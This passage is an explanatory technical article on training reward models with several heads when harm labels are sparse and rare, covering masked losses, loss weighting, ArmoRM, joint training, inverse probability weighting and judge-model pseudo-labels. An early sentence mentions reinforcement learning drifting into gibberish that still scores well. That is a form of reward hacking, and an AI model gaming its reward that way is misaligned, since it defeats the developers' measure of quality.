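# Sparse and imbalanced labels in multi-task reward models

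## How one reward model learns many scores from uneven labels

A reward model scores responses to prompts, and developers use the scores to train another model, usually a chat assistant, or to select among its outputs. People can compare or rate only a limited number of responses by hand, but training an assistant requires a score for every response it produces during training, so developers fit a reward model to the human judgements they have and use it to score the rest. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta collected over a million human comparisons between pairs of responses for its Llama 2 assistants and used the resulting scores in two ways. In rejection sampling, the assistant writes several responses to a prompt and the developers fine-tune it on the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the assistant's parameters step by step so that its responses score higher.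 *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) describes the usual safeguard for reinforcement learning, a penalty for moving too far from the original model, without which training can end in gibberish that scores well.

One overall score cannot show whether a response lost marks for being unhelpful, dishonest or dangerous. Many reward models therefore give several scores, but some of these usually have more human labels to learn from than others.

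### Backbone and heads

The larger part of a reward model is its backbone, normally a language model from which developers have removed the final layer that predicts the next word. A prompt $x$ and a response $y$ go in, and a list of numbers comes out, the features $f_\theta(x,y)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the backbone's parameters. On top sit the heads, one per score. In the simplest design, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, use, a head is a single set of weights $w_k$ that turns the features into a score:

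$$r_k(x,y) = w_k^\top f_\theta(x,y)$$

The backbone is far larger than a head, so a head can do little more than read off what the backbone's features already contain. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for examining reward models, covers two with 8-billion-parameter backbones, Skywork with a single head and ArmoRM with 19 objectives. Skywork's features are 4,096 numbers wide, so a linear head on them needs only 4,096 weights. *SafeSpec* (2026) attaches a larger, two-layer safety head to a language model, but its 13 to 33 million parameters are still less than 0.05% of the backbone.

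### Three losses

A loss measures how far a score is from the human label, and training reduces it. The form of the loss depends on the type of label.

Where annotators have compared two responses to the same prompt, developers use the Bradley–Terry loss. With $y_c$ for the response that annotators chose and $y_r$ for the one they rejected,

$$L_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

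The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response scores two points higher, and 2.13 when it scores two points lower. It depends only on the difference between the scores. *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that adding any quantity that depends on the prompt alone to both scores leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of 4 on one prompt does not necessarily indicate a better response than a score of 2 on another.

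Ratings call for squared error. If annotators gave the response a rating $s_k$ on attribute $k$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SE}} = \big(r_k(x,y) - s_k\big)^2$$

*HelpSteer2* scores responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. These scores mean the same thing from prompt to prompt.

A harm label is usually a yes or a no. Let $t_k$ be 1 if the harm is present and 0 if it is absent, and let $p_k = \sigma(r_k(x,y))$ be the model's probability of harm. The loss is then binary cross-entropy:

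$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\big[t_k \log p_k + (1-t_k)\log(1-p_k)\big]$$

If a head gives a response a 1% probability of harm, its loss is 4.61 when the response is harmful and 0.01 when it is harmless. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) computes this loss separately for each of 14 harm categories, so one response can belong to several categories. GLiGuard is a safety classifier rather than a reward model, but the loss is the same.

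For the main objective, developers can often choose between comparisons and ratings, and the evidence on which works better is mixed. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) tested both on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model ranks the better of two responses higher. Ratings scored 92.7 and comparisons 93.0, while training on ratings first and then comparisons scored 93.7. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compared the two kinds of label on the same responses across a pool of base models, and ratings did much better. The choice of base model may explain the disagreement, since *HelpSteer2-Preference* used models of about 70 billion parameters.

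A harm score can also be trained on both kinds of label together. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trains one on comparisons ("which response is more harmful?") and adds a classification term for each response's own label, harmful or harmless. The comparisons rank the responses, and the classification term sets a zero point that a ranking loss alone would not provide, with harmful responses above it and harmless ones below.

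### The training total

To train all the heads together, developers add up their losses:

$$L(\theta, w_1, \dots, w_K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k\, L_k(\theta, w_k)$$

Here $L_k$ is the loss of head $k$ and $\lambda_k$ is its head weight. Zhang and colleagues add a Bradley–Terry loss and a squared-error loss, which amounts to setting both weights to 1. *Pragma-VL* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses one adjustable number, $\lambda$, and weights the Bradley–Terry loss by $1-\lambda$ and the squared error by $\lambda$.

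Training moves each parameter against the gradient, the direction in which the total rises fastest. For the two groups of parameters the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = \lambda_k \frac{\partial L_k}{\partial w_k}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k \frac{\partial L_k}{\partial \theta}$$

Only the helpfulness loss updates the weights of the helpfulness head, but every head's loss updates the shared backbone. A head with few labels therefore depends on features that the other losses may have shaped to predict other scores.

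### Three kinds of unevenness

In an invented data set of 100,000 training examples, each a response, annotators have rated every response for helpfulness. They have checked 5,000 for encouragement of self-harm and found it in 50. The self-harm label has a coverage of 5%, the share of all examples that have the label, and a positive rate of 1%, the share of checked examples that encourage self-harm.

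The first difficulty in these data is missing labels. The dataset has no self-harm label for 95,000 responses, and a missing label does not mean "no". Developers usually leave missing labels out of the loss calculation, a method called a masked loss.

Rare positives are a separate problem from missing labels. Among the responses that annotators checked, 4,950 are negative and 50 are positive. If the developer paid to have all 100,000 responses checked and found the harm at the same rate, no labels would be missing and the model would have 1,000 positives to learn from, but 99% of the labels would still be "safe".

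Finally, the heads have very different amounts of data. Helpfulness has 20 labels for every one on self-harm, and this ratio would be the same even if half of the 5,000 checked responses were harmful. A random batch of 100 responses gives the backbone 100 helpfulness labels and about five self-harm labels, with one self-harm positive every twenty batches on average. Missing labels alone do not cause this disparity. If annotators had rated half of the responses for helpfulness and checked the other half for self-harm, both heads would have missing labels but equal amounts of data. Public data sets show a milder disparity. For example, *Llama 2* lists 122,387 Anthropic comparisons for helpfulness and 43,966 for harmlessness.

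### One model or several

The simplest argument for a shared backbone is that it saves computation. A single pass through it produces the features for every head, whereas two separate models need two passes for each response, and reinforcement learning requires scores for a great many responses. A statistical argument, which predates reward models, is that pooling data from several tasks helps protect against overfitting. *Unleashing the Power of Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Dai and colleagues, 2024), a survey of methods that train one model on several tasks, lists this benefit alongside savings in computation and storage. Fifty positive examples are very few for training a network of 8 billion parameters to recognize encouragement of self-harm. They may be more useful if 100,000 helpfulness ratings have already trained the backbone to represent the tone and advice of a response.

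Zhang and colleagues trained heads for the five *HelpSteer2* attributes on about 20,000 rated responses, using a 7-billion-parameter Mistral backbone, and the heads scored 66.0 on RewardBench. When they trained the same heads jointly with a Bradley–Terry head on 40,000 comparisons, the attribute heads' score rose to 79.9, and their result in the benchmark's safety category rose from 54.3 to 83.6. With 240,000 rated responses and a larger set of comparisons, joint training raised the average by only 4.4 points, and the result on difficult chat prompts fell from 65.1 to 61.0. The Bradley–Terry head also improved with joint training on a smaller backbone, where its average rose from 64.2 to 71.0 in the 40,000-comparison setting.

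This is good evidence that a head with little data can benefit from joint training with a head that has more. It is weaker evidence about rare harms, because none of the five attributes is a harm and every response in that data set is rated on all of them. *HelpSteer2* reports that models trained on its attributes did unexpectedly well in RewardBench's safety category, so a high score there does not require harm labels. Zhang and colleagues also give a proof that joint training lowers the error of both kinds of head as data grow, but it assumes that the attribute scores, taken together, rise with overall preference. That assumption can fail for helpfulness and self-harm, because a clear and complete answer to a dangerous request may be both the most helpful response and the most harmful.

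Wen and colleagues, who work on assistants that read images and text, found that the training schedule also affects accuracy. Heads trained jointly with an overall score picked the more harmless response of a pair 92.6% of the time and the more helpful one 94.6% of the time. When they trained the heads first, froze them and fitted a small network on top for the overall score, the figures were 87.9% and 92.6%. Every response in their data had both labels, and both designs used a shared backbone.

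Other developers have kept the scores in separate models. Meta did so for Llama 2, reasoning that helpfulness and safety sometimes conflict, which may make it harder for a single model to score both. On Meta's safety test set, the safety model chose the better response in 64.5% of pairs and the helpfulness model in 62.8%. On the helpfulness test set, the safety model did so in 56.2% of pairs and the helpfulness model in 63.2%. Each model beat the other on its own test set, but the comparison didn't include a model with one backbone and two heads, so the results don't show whether that would have done worse. Meta also mixed 10% helpfulness comparisons into the safety model's training data and found that they especially helped with pairs in which both responses were safe.

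Dai and colleagues separate the two scores for a different reason. Their annotators rank helpfulness and harm independently, and training then keeps harm below a limit rather than adding the two scores together. Separate models can also differ in size. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) pairs a 70-billion-parameter helpfulness model with an 8-billion-parameter safety model, which reduces the compute needed for the second pass.

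In the invented data set, a separate self-harm model would train only on the 5,000 checked responses. It would have no empty cells, and no helpfulness loss could pull its backbone away from the self-harm task. But it would still have only 50 positives, and its features would lose whatever the helpfulness ratings could have contributed.

### Measuring a head that can be right by answering "safe"

Accuracy, the share of responses that a head classifies correctly, is close to useless for a rare harm. A self-harm head that always answers "safe" is right on 4,950 of the 5,000 checked responses, so it is 99% accurate even though it misses all 50 harmful ones. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) gives the same warning for medical notes. If 5% of notes document a condition, a model that always answers "negative" is 95% accurate.

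Precision and recall measure only how well the head detects harm. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful, and recall is the share of truly harmful responses that the head flags. Both depend on the threshold, the probability of harm above which the developer counts a response as flagged. A working self-harm head might give the following results on the 5,000 checked responses.

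| Threshold | Flagged | Truly harmful among the flagged | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0% | 99.0% |
| Strict | 25 | 20 | 80% | 40% | 99.3% |
| Middle | 100 | 40 | 40% | 80% | 98.6% |
| Loose | 450 | 45 | 10% | 90% | 91.8% |

At the middle threshold, the head flags 40 of the 50 harmful responses but is less accurate than the head that never flags anything.

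The AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall, plotted across all thresholds. A perfect head scores 1. A head that flags at random has a precision near the positive rate at any recall, so it scores about 0.01 in this example. Because this baseline changes with the positive rate, AUPRC figures from data sets with different positive rates are not directly comparable.

Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, report AUPRC on 41,944 prompts with responses, of which 3.66% were harmful. They fine-tuned Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, on prompts together with responses. When they withheld the response at test time, its AUPRC was 0.052, barely above the 0.037 expected from random scoring. It still caught 85% of the harmful cases, but 93% of its flags were false alarms. When it was given the response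 too, its AUPRC was 0.885.

Ranking accuracy, the usual metric for reward models, can also miss large changes in a model's scores. In an experiment in *Llama 2*, Meta added a classification loss on safe and unsafe responses to its safety model's ranking loss. The share of pairs ranked correctly rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%, while recall of unsafe responses at a fixed threshold rose from 73.0% to 90.4%. The recall gain calls for caution because Meta doesn't report precision, and a model that lowered every response's score would show a similar rise. Unsafe responses were also common in Meta's safety data, at about 44% of the total.

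When harms are rare, even the right measure is noisy. Mishra and colleagues' test set held about 249 harmful responses, and the 95% confidence interval around their best AUPRC still ran from 0.84 to 0.93. If a developer set aside a fifth of the invented self-harm labels for testing, with the same share of positives in both sets, there would be ten positives for testing and forty for training. A single positive response in the test set would then change recall by ten percentage points.

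## Training when most labels are missing

In the invented data set, 95,000 of the 100,000 responses have no self-harm label, so the training program needs a rule for those empty cells. The usual masked loss skips them. This avoids treating "not checked" as "not harmful", but it doesn't determine how much each head's labels should weigh in the total loss, or whether the checked responses resemble the unchecked ones.

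### The masked loss

Let $m_{ik}$ be 1 if example $i$ has a label for head $k$ and 0 if it does not. The program first writes a placeholder, usually zero, into every empty cell, so that it can compute a loss $\ell_{ik}$ for all cells at once. It then multiplies each loss by its mask value, which sets the losses on placeholders to zero, and adds up the rest:

$$L = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \sum_k m_{ik}\,\ell_{ik}$$

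Here $Z$ is a normalising constant that divides the sum. A missing label contributes nothing to the gradient, so it does not update its head or the backbone. A response with missing labels still trains the backbone through the labels it has.

Treating a missing label as a "no" gives some harmful responses a "safe" label, even though the guess is nearly always right when a harm is rare. If the unchecked responses encourage self-harm as often as the checked ones, 94,050 of the 95,000 guesses are correct and 950 harmful responses are labeled "safe", nineteen for every confirmed positive.

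Suppose a share $p$ of a group of similar responses is harmful, annotators check a random share $c$ of the group, and unchecked responses are labeled negative. Only a share $cp$ of the group then has a positive label, and binary cross-entropy is lowest when the head predicts exactly that share. With $c$ at 5%, a response with an 80% chance of being harmful gets a predicted probability of 4%. If $c$ is the same everywhere, the head can still rank responses correctly and its AUPRC may look good, but a threshold of 50% would never flag anything. If $c$ varies, the ranking can fail too. A response with an 80% chance of being harmful would score 0.8% if annotators check 1% of its group, while one with a 20% chance would score 2% if they check 10% of its group. A masked loss would instead train the head to predict 80% and 20%.

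### ArmoRM's merged data

Most cells are empty when developers merge data sets that rate different things. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) merged eight public data sets to train the 19 heads of ArmoRM. HelpSteer and UltraFeedback each rate responses on five attributes, and CodeUltraFeedback rates code on five more. BeaverTails only labels responses as safe or unsafe, and the four other data sets also give one rating per response. Based on the sizes listed in the paper, the merged data have about 585,400 examples and 1.89 million labels, which leaves 83% of the cells empty. The safety label covers 5.1% of the examples, close to the coverage of self-harm in the invented data set.

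The eight data sets use different scales, so Wang, Xiong and colleagues converted every rating to a scale from 0 to 1, which affects the balance between heads. An error of one tenth of the range is 0.9 points on UltraFeedback's 1-to-10 scale, 0.4 points on HelpSteer's 0-to-4 scale and 0.1 on the yes-or-no safety label. The squared errors are 0.81, 0.16 and 0.01, so without the conversion the same relative error would have added 81 times as much to the loss on UltraFeedback as on safety.

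The model keeps separate heads for attributes that look alike but come from different data sets. For example, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback both include helpfulness ratings, but each has its own head because 200 annotators in the United States rated HelpSteer and GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback, following different instructions. The exception is a small mathematics data set of 2,400 examples, which shares UltraFeedback's instruction-following head.

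ArmoRM's training loss left out missing ratings. Filling the gaps with zeros would have been especially harmful for the safety label, which is 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. The zeros would have marked about 555,000 responses as unsafe, including ordinary help with code and mathematics. The safety head could then have lowered its loss by learning to recognise which data set a response came from.

### Weights hidden in the average

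The masked loss does not specify $Z$, and the choice of $Z$ may weight the heads in ways the developer did not intend. The developer can divide by the total number of labels, which counts every label equally, average within each example and then over examples, or average within each head and then over heads. The table gives each data set's share of the total weight under these three rules. The shares are calculated from the sizes that Wang, Xiong and colleagues list and are not results from their paper.

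| Data set | Heads | Examples | Every label equal | Averaged within examples | Averaged within heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, with the mathematics set | 5 | 242,400 | 63.8% | 41.4% | 26.3% |
| Prometheus | 1 | 200,000 | 10.6% | 34.2% | 5.3% |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 5 | 50,000 | 13.3% | 8.5% | 26.3% |
| HelpSteer | 5 | 35,000 | 9.3% | 6.0% | 26.3% |
| BeaverTails (safety) | 1 | 30,000 | 1.6% | 5.1% | 5.3% |
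| Argilla-Capybara | 1 | 15,000 | 0.8% | 2.6% | 5.3% |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 1 | 13,000 | 0.7% | 2.2% | 5.3% |

The safety label's share of the total weight more than triples when the developer stops counting every label equally. Averaging within examples raises the share because a BeaverTails response's only label keeps the example's whole weight, while each of UltraFeedback's labels gets a fifth. In the invented data set, the same rule lowers the self-harm label's share because every response with that label also has a helpfulness label, and the two split the example's weight. Self-harm gets 4.8% of the total if every label counts equally, 2.5% with averaging within examples and 50% with averaging within heads.

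Averaging within heads makes the gradient from a sparse head vary more between batches than the gradient from a dense one, because programs usually compute the average one batch at a time. If a batch has only one label for a head, that label determines the head's entire contribution to the loss. With ArmoRM's listed sizes, a random batch of 64 examples contains about three safety labels on average, and about 3% of batches contain none. For the smallest head, from Argilla-OpenOrca, 24% of batches contain no labels. Developers can also choose the head weights, but the effect of a weight depends on which average the program uses.

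### When the weights make no difference

In ArmoRM itself, none of these head weights would have changed the result. Wang, Xiong and colleagues took the backbone from an existing Llama 3 reward model, which four of the paper's five authors had helped to train on comparisons, and they froze it. They saved the features of every response to disk and fitted the 19 linear heads to them with a standard regression solver on an ordinary processor. (A gating layer, which they trained afterwards, merges the 19 scores into one.)

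With the backbone fixed, each loss depends only on the weights of its own head, so the training total separates:

$$\min_{w_1,\dots,w_K} \sum_k \lambda_k L_k(w_k) = \sum_k \lambda_k \min_{w_k} L_k(w_k)$$

Multiplying $L_k$ by a positive number changes the value of the loss but not the $w_k$ that minimises it. The safety head therefore ends up with the same weights at a share of 1.6% or 5.3% as it would if the developer trained it alone on BeaverTails. Heads affect each other only when training also updates parameters they share.

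The result applies only to weights that are constant within a head. Averaging within examples would give each response in the mathematics set five times the weight of an UltraFeedback response in the instruction-following head they share. This would raise the mathematics set's share of that head's total weight from 1% to almost 5% and change the solution even with a frozen backbone. Head weights also matter if the developer applies the same penalty on large parameters to every head, because the penalty has more effect on a head with a small $\lambda_k$. They can also matter if training stops before every head has reached its minimum.

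Freezing the backbone fully protects the main objective, because safety labels cannot alter the features that the helpfulness head uses. It also prevents those labels from adding features that the backbone lacks. Zhang and colleagues measured how much freezing can reduce accuracy, using a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. With 400,000 comparisons, a preference head on a frozen backbone ranked 63.8% of held-out pairs correctly, against 72.1% when training could also change the backbone. With 40,000 comparisons, the gap was smaller, at 63.9% against 68.8%. Their frozen backbone was a general chat model, so the loss may be smaller for ArmoRM, whose backbone had already been trained to score responses.

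### Giving the mask to the model

Heads on a frozen backbone can still compete if they share other parameters. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) keeps ArmoRM's backbone frozen but replaces its separate linear heads with one small transformer that produces all 19 scores together. The transformer works by diffusion. During training, it learns to predict the random noise added to human ratings, using the noisy ratings and the backbone's features. To score a new response, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in ten steps. Different starting noise gives different scores, and the developers average the scores from 32 runs.

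The training loss is a masked squared error on the noise, averaged within each example. Based on ArmoRM's listed dataset sizes, safety would get about 5.1% of the total weight. That share matters here because all 19 scores come from the same trainable transformer.

The mask is also an input to the transformer in this design. The program fills missing ratings with zeros before adding noise, but zero is also the lowest real rating. The mask lets the transformer distinguish an unlabelled attribute from a low rating. At scoring time, Wang, He and colleagues set every mask value to 1 so that the transformer treats all 19 attributes as present. But no example in ArmoRM's listed data has more than five labels, so the transformer is never trained with a full mask. The pattern of the mask also reveals which data set a training example came from, and the transformer may learn to rely on this information,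 which is unavailable when it scores new responses.

The diffusion model averaged 66.2 on six benchmark measures and ArmoRM averaged 62.3, with the same backbone and largely the same training data. More than half of the total gain came from one measure, pairwise accuracy on RMB, where the diffusion model scored 78.0 and ArmoRM 64.6. On RewardBench 2, the diffusion model scored slightly lower than ArmoRM, 65.6 against 66.5, and it scored only 56.5 with one sample instead of 32. The reward model that supplied the backbone averaged 64.3 with its original single head, 2.0 points above ArmoRM, so about half of the diffusion model's advantage over ArmoRM only restores the original model's performance.

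The diffusion model has an entirely different head from ArmoRM and merges the scores with a plain average instead of a gating layer, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the mask input. The safety score is also hard to judge from the average results. The diffusion model ranked 74.0% of pairs correctly on the harmlessness part of RMB, compared with 80.8% on the helpfulness part.

### A dense preference head beside sparse attribute heads

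Once training can change the backbone, a well-labelled head can shape features for a poorly labelled one. Zhang and colleagues' joint model, which they call SMORM, relies on this. Its loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{D_S}\big[-\log \sigma\big(r_0(x,y_c) - r_0(x,y_r)\big)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{D_M}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k(x,y) - s_k\big)^2\Big]$$

where $r_0$ is the preference head, $D_S$ the set of comparisons and $D_M$ the set of rated responses. The two sets need not share any examples, so this is a masked loss in which a response may have a comparison, a set of ratings or both. The program averages over each set separately. With 40,000 comparisons and 20,000 rated responses, a single rated response therefore counts twice as much as a single comparison.

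The attribute heads improved on the smaller Gemma backbone as they did on Mistral. In the smaller data setting, joint training on Gemma raised their RewardBench average from 55.8 to 65.4 and their safety result from 57.4 to 75.8. For the preference head, which serves the main objective, the benefit depended on how much data it had. On Mistral, its safety result rose from 64.9 to 80.5 with 40,000 comparisons. With 400,000, the result was already high without joint training, and it fell slightly, from 86.7 to 85.9.

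Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the scores stay reliable when a developer optimises against them. They used the reward model to choose the best of up to 405 responses. A larger reward model stood in for human judgement and scored the chosen response. A combination of two separately trained models did worse than a preference model alone, because the weak attribute scores made the sum less reliable. The jointly trained preference head did better than both, even without the attribute scores. However, the larger model measures general preference, so the test does not show whether the chosen responses were safer.

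Their first theorem gives a reason why the preference head could carry information about the attributes. It states that

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k(x,y) \;\geq\; c\, r_0(x,y) - \varepsilon, \qquad c \propto \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the covariance between the ratings on attribute $k$ and the preference score, and $\varepsilon$ is a fixed allowance. If the covariances add up to a positive number, a high preference score guarantees a minimum for the average attribute score. Zhang and colleagues defend this condition on the ground that better responses tend to be better in several respects at once.

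The condition concerns only the sum of the covariances. Suppose four quality attributes have covariances of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and harmlessness has −0.4 because people who asked a dangerous question preferred the answers that helped them. The sum is 0.5, so the theorem applies. But the proof splits each attribute score into a part proportional to the preference score and a remainder, and for harmlessness the proportional part has a negative coefficient. A higher preference score would therefore raise the guaranteed average while lowering harmlessness. The guarantee may also have no practical value, since $\varepsilon$ grows without limit as the features of the compared responses become nearly redundant.

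Whether harmlessness has a negative covariance with helpfulness depends on the prompts. In Meta's Llama 2 experiments, the helpfulness model picked the better response in 62.8% of the safety pairs, which suggests that the two qualities went together more often than not in that data. That average can hide a minority of dangerous prompts on which the two qualities conflict, and those are the prompts for which a developer needs a safety head.

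Their second theorem states that joint training lowers the error of both kinds of head. It depends less on the sign of the correlation than its stated assumptions suggest. The proof measures the information each head's labels give about the backbone's parameters, and the attribute heads contribute squared terms, which are positive whether the correlation is positive or negative. Labels for a harm that is negatively correlated with preference could therefore still help train the backbone. The more demanding assumption is that a single setting of the backbone fits every head, and that the model has enough capacity and training to find it. The proof no longer applies if the backbone has to trade accuracy on one head for accuracy on another.

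### Labels missing for a reason

The checked responses have so far been a random sample, but developers usually send annotators suspicious responses instead. Suppose a keyword filter marks 10,000 of the 100,000 hypothetical responses as suspicious. Of these, 800 encourage self-harm, as do 180 of the other 90,000. Annotators check 4,000 suspicious responses and find 320 positives, and check 1,000 of the others and find 2. The positive rate is 6.4% among the checked responses but just under 1% among all 100,000.

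Inverse probability weighting corrects for this. Each checked response gets a weight of $1/\pi_i$, where $\pi_i$ is the probability that annotators would check it:

$$L_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{m_{ik}}{\pi_i}\,\ell_{ik}$$

A response enters the sum with probability $\pi_i$ and is then weighted by $1/\pi_i$, so on average it counts once. In the example, suspicious responses have a 40% chance of being checked and a weight of 2.5, while the others have a 1 in 90 chance and a weight of 90. The weighted count of positives is $320 \times 2.5 + 2 \times 90 = 980$, which matches the true number.

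The correction makes the estimates noisier. If annotators had happened to find three positives among the ordinary responses instead of two, the estimate would have risen to 1,070. By a standard formula for weighted samples, the 5,000 weighted labels give averages about as precise as 1,230 labels from a random sample. If annotators check only suspicious cases, $\pi_i$ is zero for all other responses, and weighting cannot make up for their missing labels. A small random sample of ordinary responses is therefore worth labeling even if it contains almost no positives.

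The weights are not always necessary. If the filter uses only the text of the prompt and response, a suspicious response is equally likely to be harmful whether or not annotators checked it. A head that can distinguish suspicious text from ordinary text will then learn the right probabilities from the masked loss alone, given enough data on both. The weights help when the head is too simple to fit both groups, and they are needed to estimate how common the harm is. The problem is harder when the reason for the check is not in the text. If users complain about some responses and annotators check those, the checked responses are more likely to be harmful than unchecked ones that look the same, and a head trained on the masked loss will overstate the risk. Weighting corrects this only if the developer records the complaints and includes them in $\pi_i$.

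### When only positives appear

Some data contain no confirmed negatives. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models that learn from actions such as copying a response. A copy indicates that the user liked the response, but users also leave good responses uncopied. A masked loss doesn't help here, because masking the uncopied responses would leave only positives, and a head could reach zero loss by predicting positive for every response.

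Their method, ImplicitRM, trains two small networks on a frozen backbone. One estimates the probability $p$ that the user liked the response, and the other the probability $t$ that a user would act on such a response at all. A copy requires both. For an uncopied response, apart from a small smoothing constant, the probability that the user liked it anyway is

$$q = \frac{p(1-t)}{1-pt}$$

Suppose a response with $p = 0.8$ answers a factual question, and users nearly always copy such answers when they like them ($t = 0.95$). If the user doesn't copy it, that is strong evidence of dislike, and $q$ is only 0.17. In casual conversation, where $t$ might be 0.05, $q$ is 0.79, so the missing copy is almost no evidence of dislike. ImplicitRM trains the preference network with a target of 1 for copied responses and $q$ for the rest, and it alternates between updating the two networks.

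Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that the resulting loss equals, on average, the loss on the true preferences, provided that the estimated probabilities are right. But the copies determine only the product $pt$, so a copy rate of 40% fits $p = 0.8$ and $t = 0.5$ as well as it fits $p = 0.5$ and $t = 0.8$. Swapping the two networks' roles also leaves the training objective unchanged, so the data alone cannot establish which network has learned preference. The derivation also assumes that liking and acting are independent given the text.

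ImplicitRM explained 79% of the variance in the true labels of PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety data set, compared with 55% for a model that treated missing feedback as negative. Removing either half of the correction lowered this to between 65% and 68%. Weighting by inverse probability explained 59% on PKU-SafeRLHF and did worse than no correction on HelpSteer. However, the weighted models still counted uncopied responses as negatives, so these results are weak evidence about weighting when annotators have confirmed the negatives. Assistants trained with ImplicitRM's scores also gave safe responses more often. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model responded safely 92.6% of the time, compared with 83.8% when trained with the uncorrected scores. The safety tests reward refusals of harmful requests and do not measure any loss of helpfulness.

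Wang, Yang and colleagues simulated the feedback by taking data with complete labels and hiding some of them, with a probability that depended on the true label rather than the kind of prompt. They also split each rating at its median, so their tests do not cover a positive rate near 1%. The reasoning still applies to harm reports from users, which require both a harmful response and a user willing to report it. If a response has a 1% chance of being harmful and users report one in ten harmful responses, the absence of a report lowers that chance only to 0.9%.

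### Filling the gaps with a judge model

A developer can have another language model fill in the missing labels. These are called pseudo-labels, and they are already common. UltraFeedback and Prometheus supply about 74% of the labels in ArmoRM's merged data, and Zhang and colleagues say GPT models mostly produced the ratings in these two datasets. They warn that a reward model can inherit the labeling model's biases and pass them on to the assistant.

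Training on human ratings gave better results than training on GPT ratings with one backbone and worse results with another. With Gemma, attribute heads scored 55.8 on RewardBench after training on 20,000 human-rated responses and 50.6 after training on 240,000 GPT-rated responses. With Mistral, they scored 66.0 using the human ratings and 76.3 using the GPT ratings. The two data sets also differ in size and in the attributes they rate, so neither result shows the effect of rater quality alone.

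For a rare harm, a judge's false alarms matter more than its misses. Suppose a judge labels the 95,000 unchecked responses in the invented data set (with the original random checks), and that it catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, rates that are also invented. It would find 855 of the 950 harmful responses and flag 1,881 harmless ones, so more than two thirds of its positives would be wrong. For only a tenth of its positives to be wrong, it could wrongly flag only one harmless response in a thousand. If every label counts equally, adding these pseudo-labels would also raise the self-harm head's share of the total weight from 4.8% to 50%, and nearly all of that weight would come from the judge's labels.

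A developer can limit the damage by giving the judge's labels a separate head, much as ArmoRM keeps human and GPT-4 ratings of helpfulness apart. The human-labelled head then stays free of the judge's errors, though the shared backbone does not unless it is frozen. Another option uses the human labels to correct the judge:

$$L_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\tilde{\ell}_{ik} + \frac{m_{ik}}{\pi_i}\big(\ell_{ik} - \tilde{\ell}_{ik}\big)\right]$$

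Here $\tilde{\ell}_{ik}$ is the loss on the judge's label and $\ell_{ik}$ is the loss on the human label. Statisticians call this a doubly robust estimate. If the checking probabilities are right, the judge's errors cancel on average, whatever they are. In the invented data set, the judge would flag 2,880 of the 100,000 responses. Among the 5,000 that annotators checked, it would typically miss 5 harmful responses and wrongly flag 99 harmless ones. Each checked response represents 20, so the correction is $20 \times (5 - 99) = -1{,}880$, which brings the estimate to the true 1,000. The correction for missed harms depends on the five missed responses, and by chance there could easily have been two or eight.

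## Finding and adding examples of rare harms

The doubly robust correction depends on a handful of harmful responses that the judge missed and annotators happened to check. Raising the positive weight, the factor that multiplies the loss on positive examples, runs into the same shortage. With a linear head, binary cross-entropy and positive weight $\alpha$, the positives contribute this gradient to the head's weights:

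$$\alpha \sum_{i:\,t_i=1} (p_i - 1)\, f_\theta(x_i,y_i)$$

A larger $\alpha$ scales the sum, but only new positive examples add terms to it. In the invented data set, the same fifty feature vectors supply the whole sum at any weight. If all fifty responses encourage cutting and none encourages starvation, no value of $\alpha$ will give the head an example of encouraging starvation. The head will still detect both if the backbone already represents them as similar, but that does not depend on the weight.

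### How rare the harms are in real traffic

The invented positive rate of 1% is high compared with published rates for rare harms. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which describes how OpenAI built its moderation classifier, reports self-harm in only 0.04% of sampled user prompts and threatening hate in 0.017%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, 0.03% suggest heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These rates are for what users write, and model responses that encourage self-harm are probably rarer still.

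If 0.04% of examples are positive, a random sample of 5,000 would contain two positives on average, and about one such sample in seven would contain none. Finding 1,000 positives would take about 2.5 million random checks.

With the same error rates, 97% of the hypothetical judge model's flags would be correct on a test set that is 39% harmful, but only about 2% would be correct on one that is 0.05% harmful. False alarms matter even more in a reward model, because each one lowers the reward of a harmless response and so makes the model worse at its main objective.

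### Letting a model choose what annotators check

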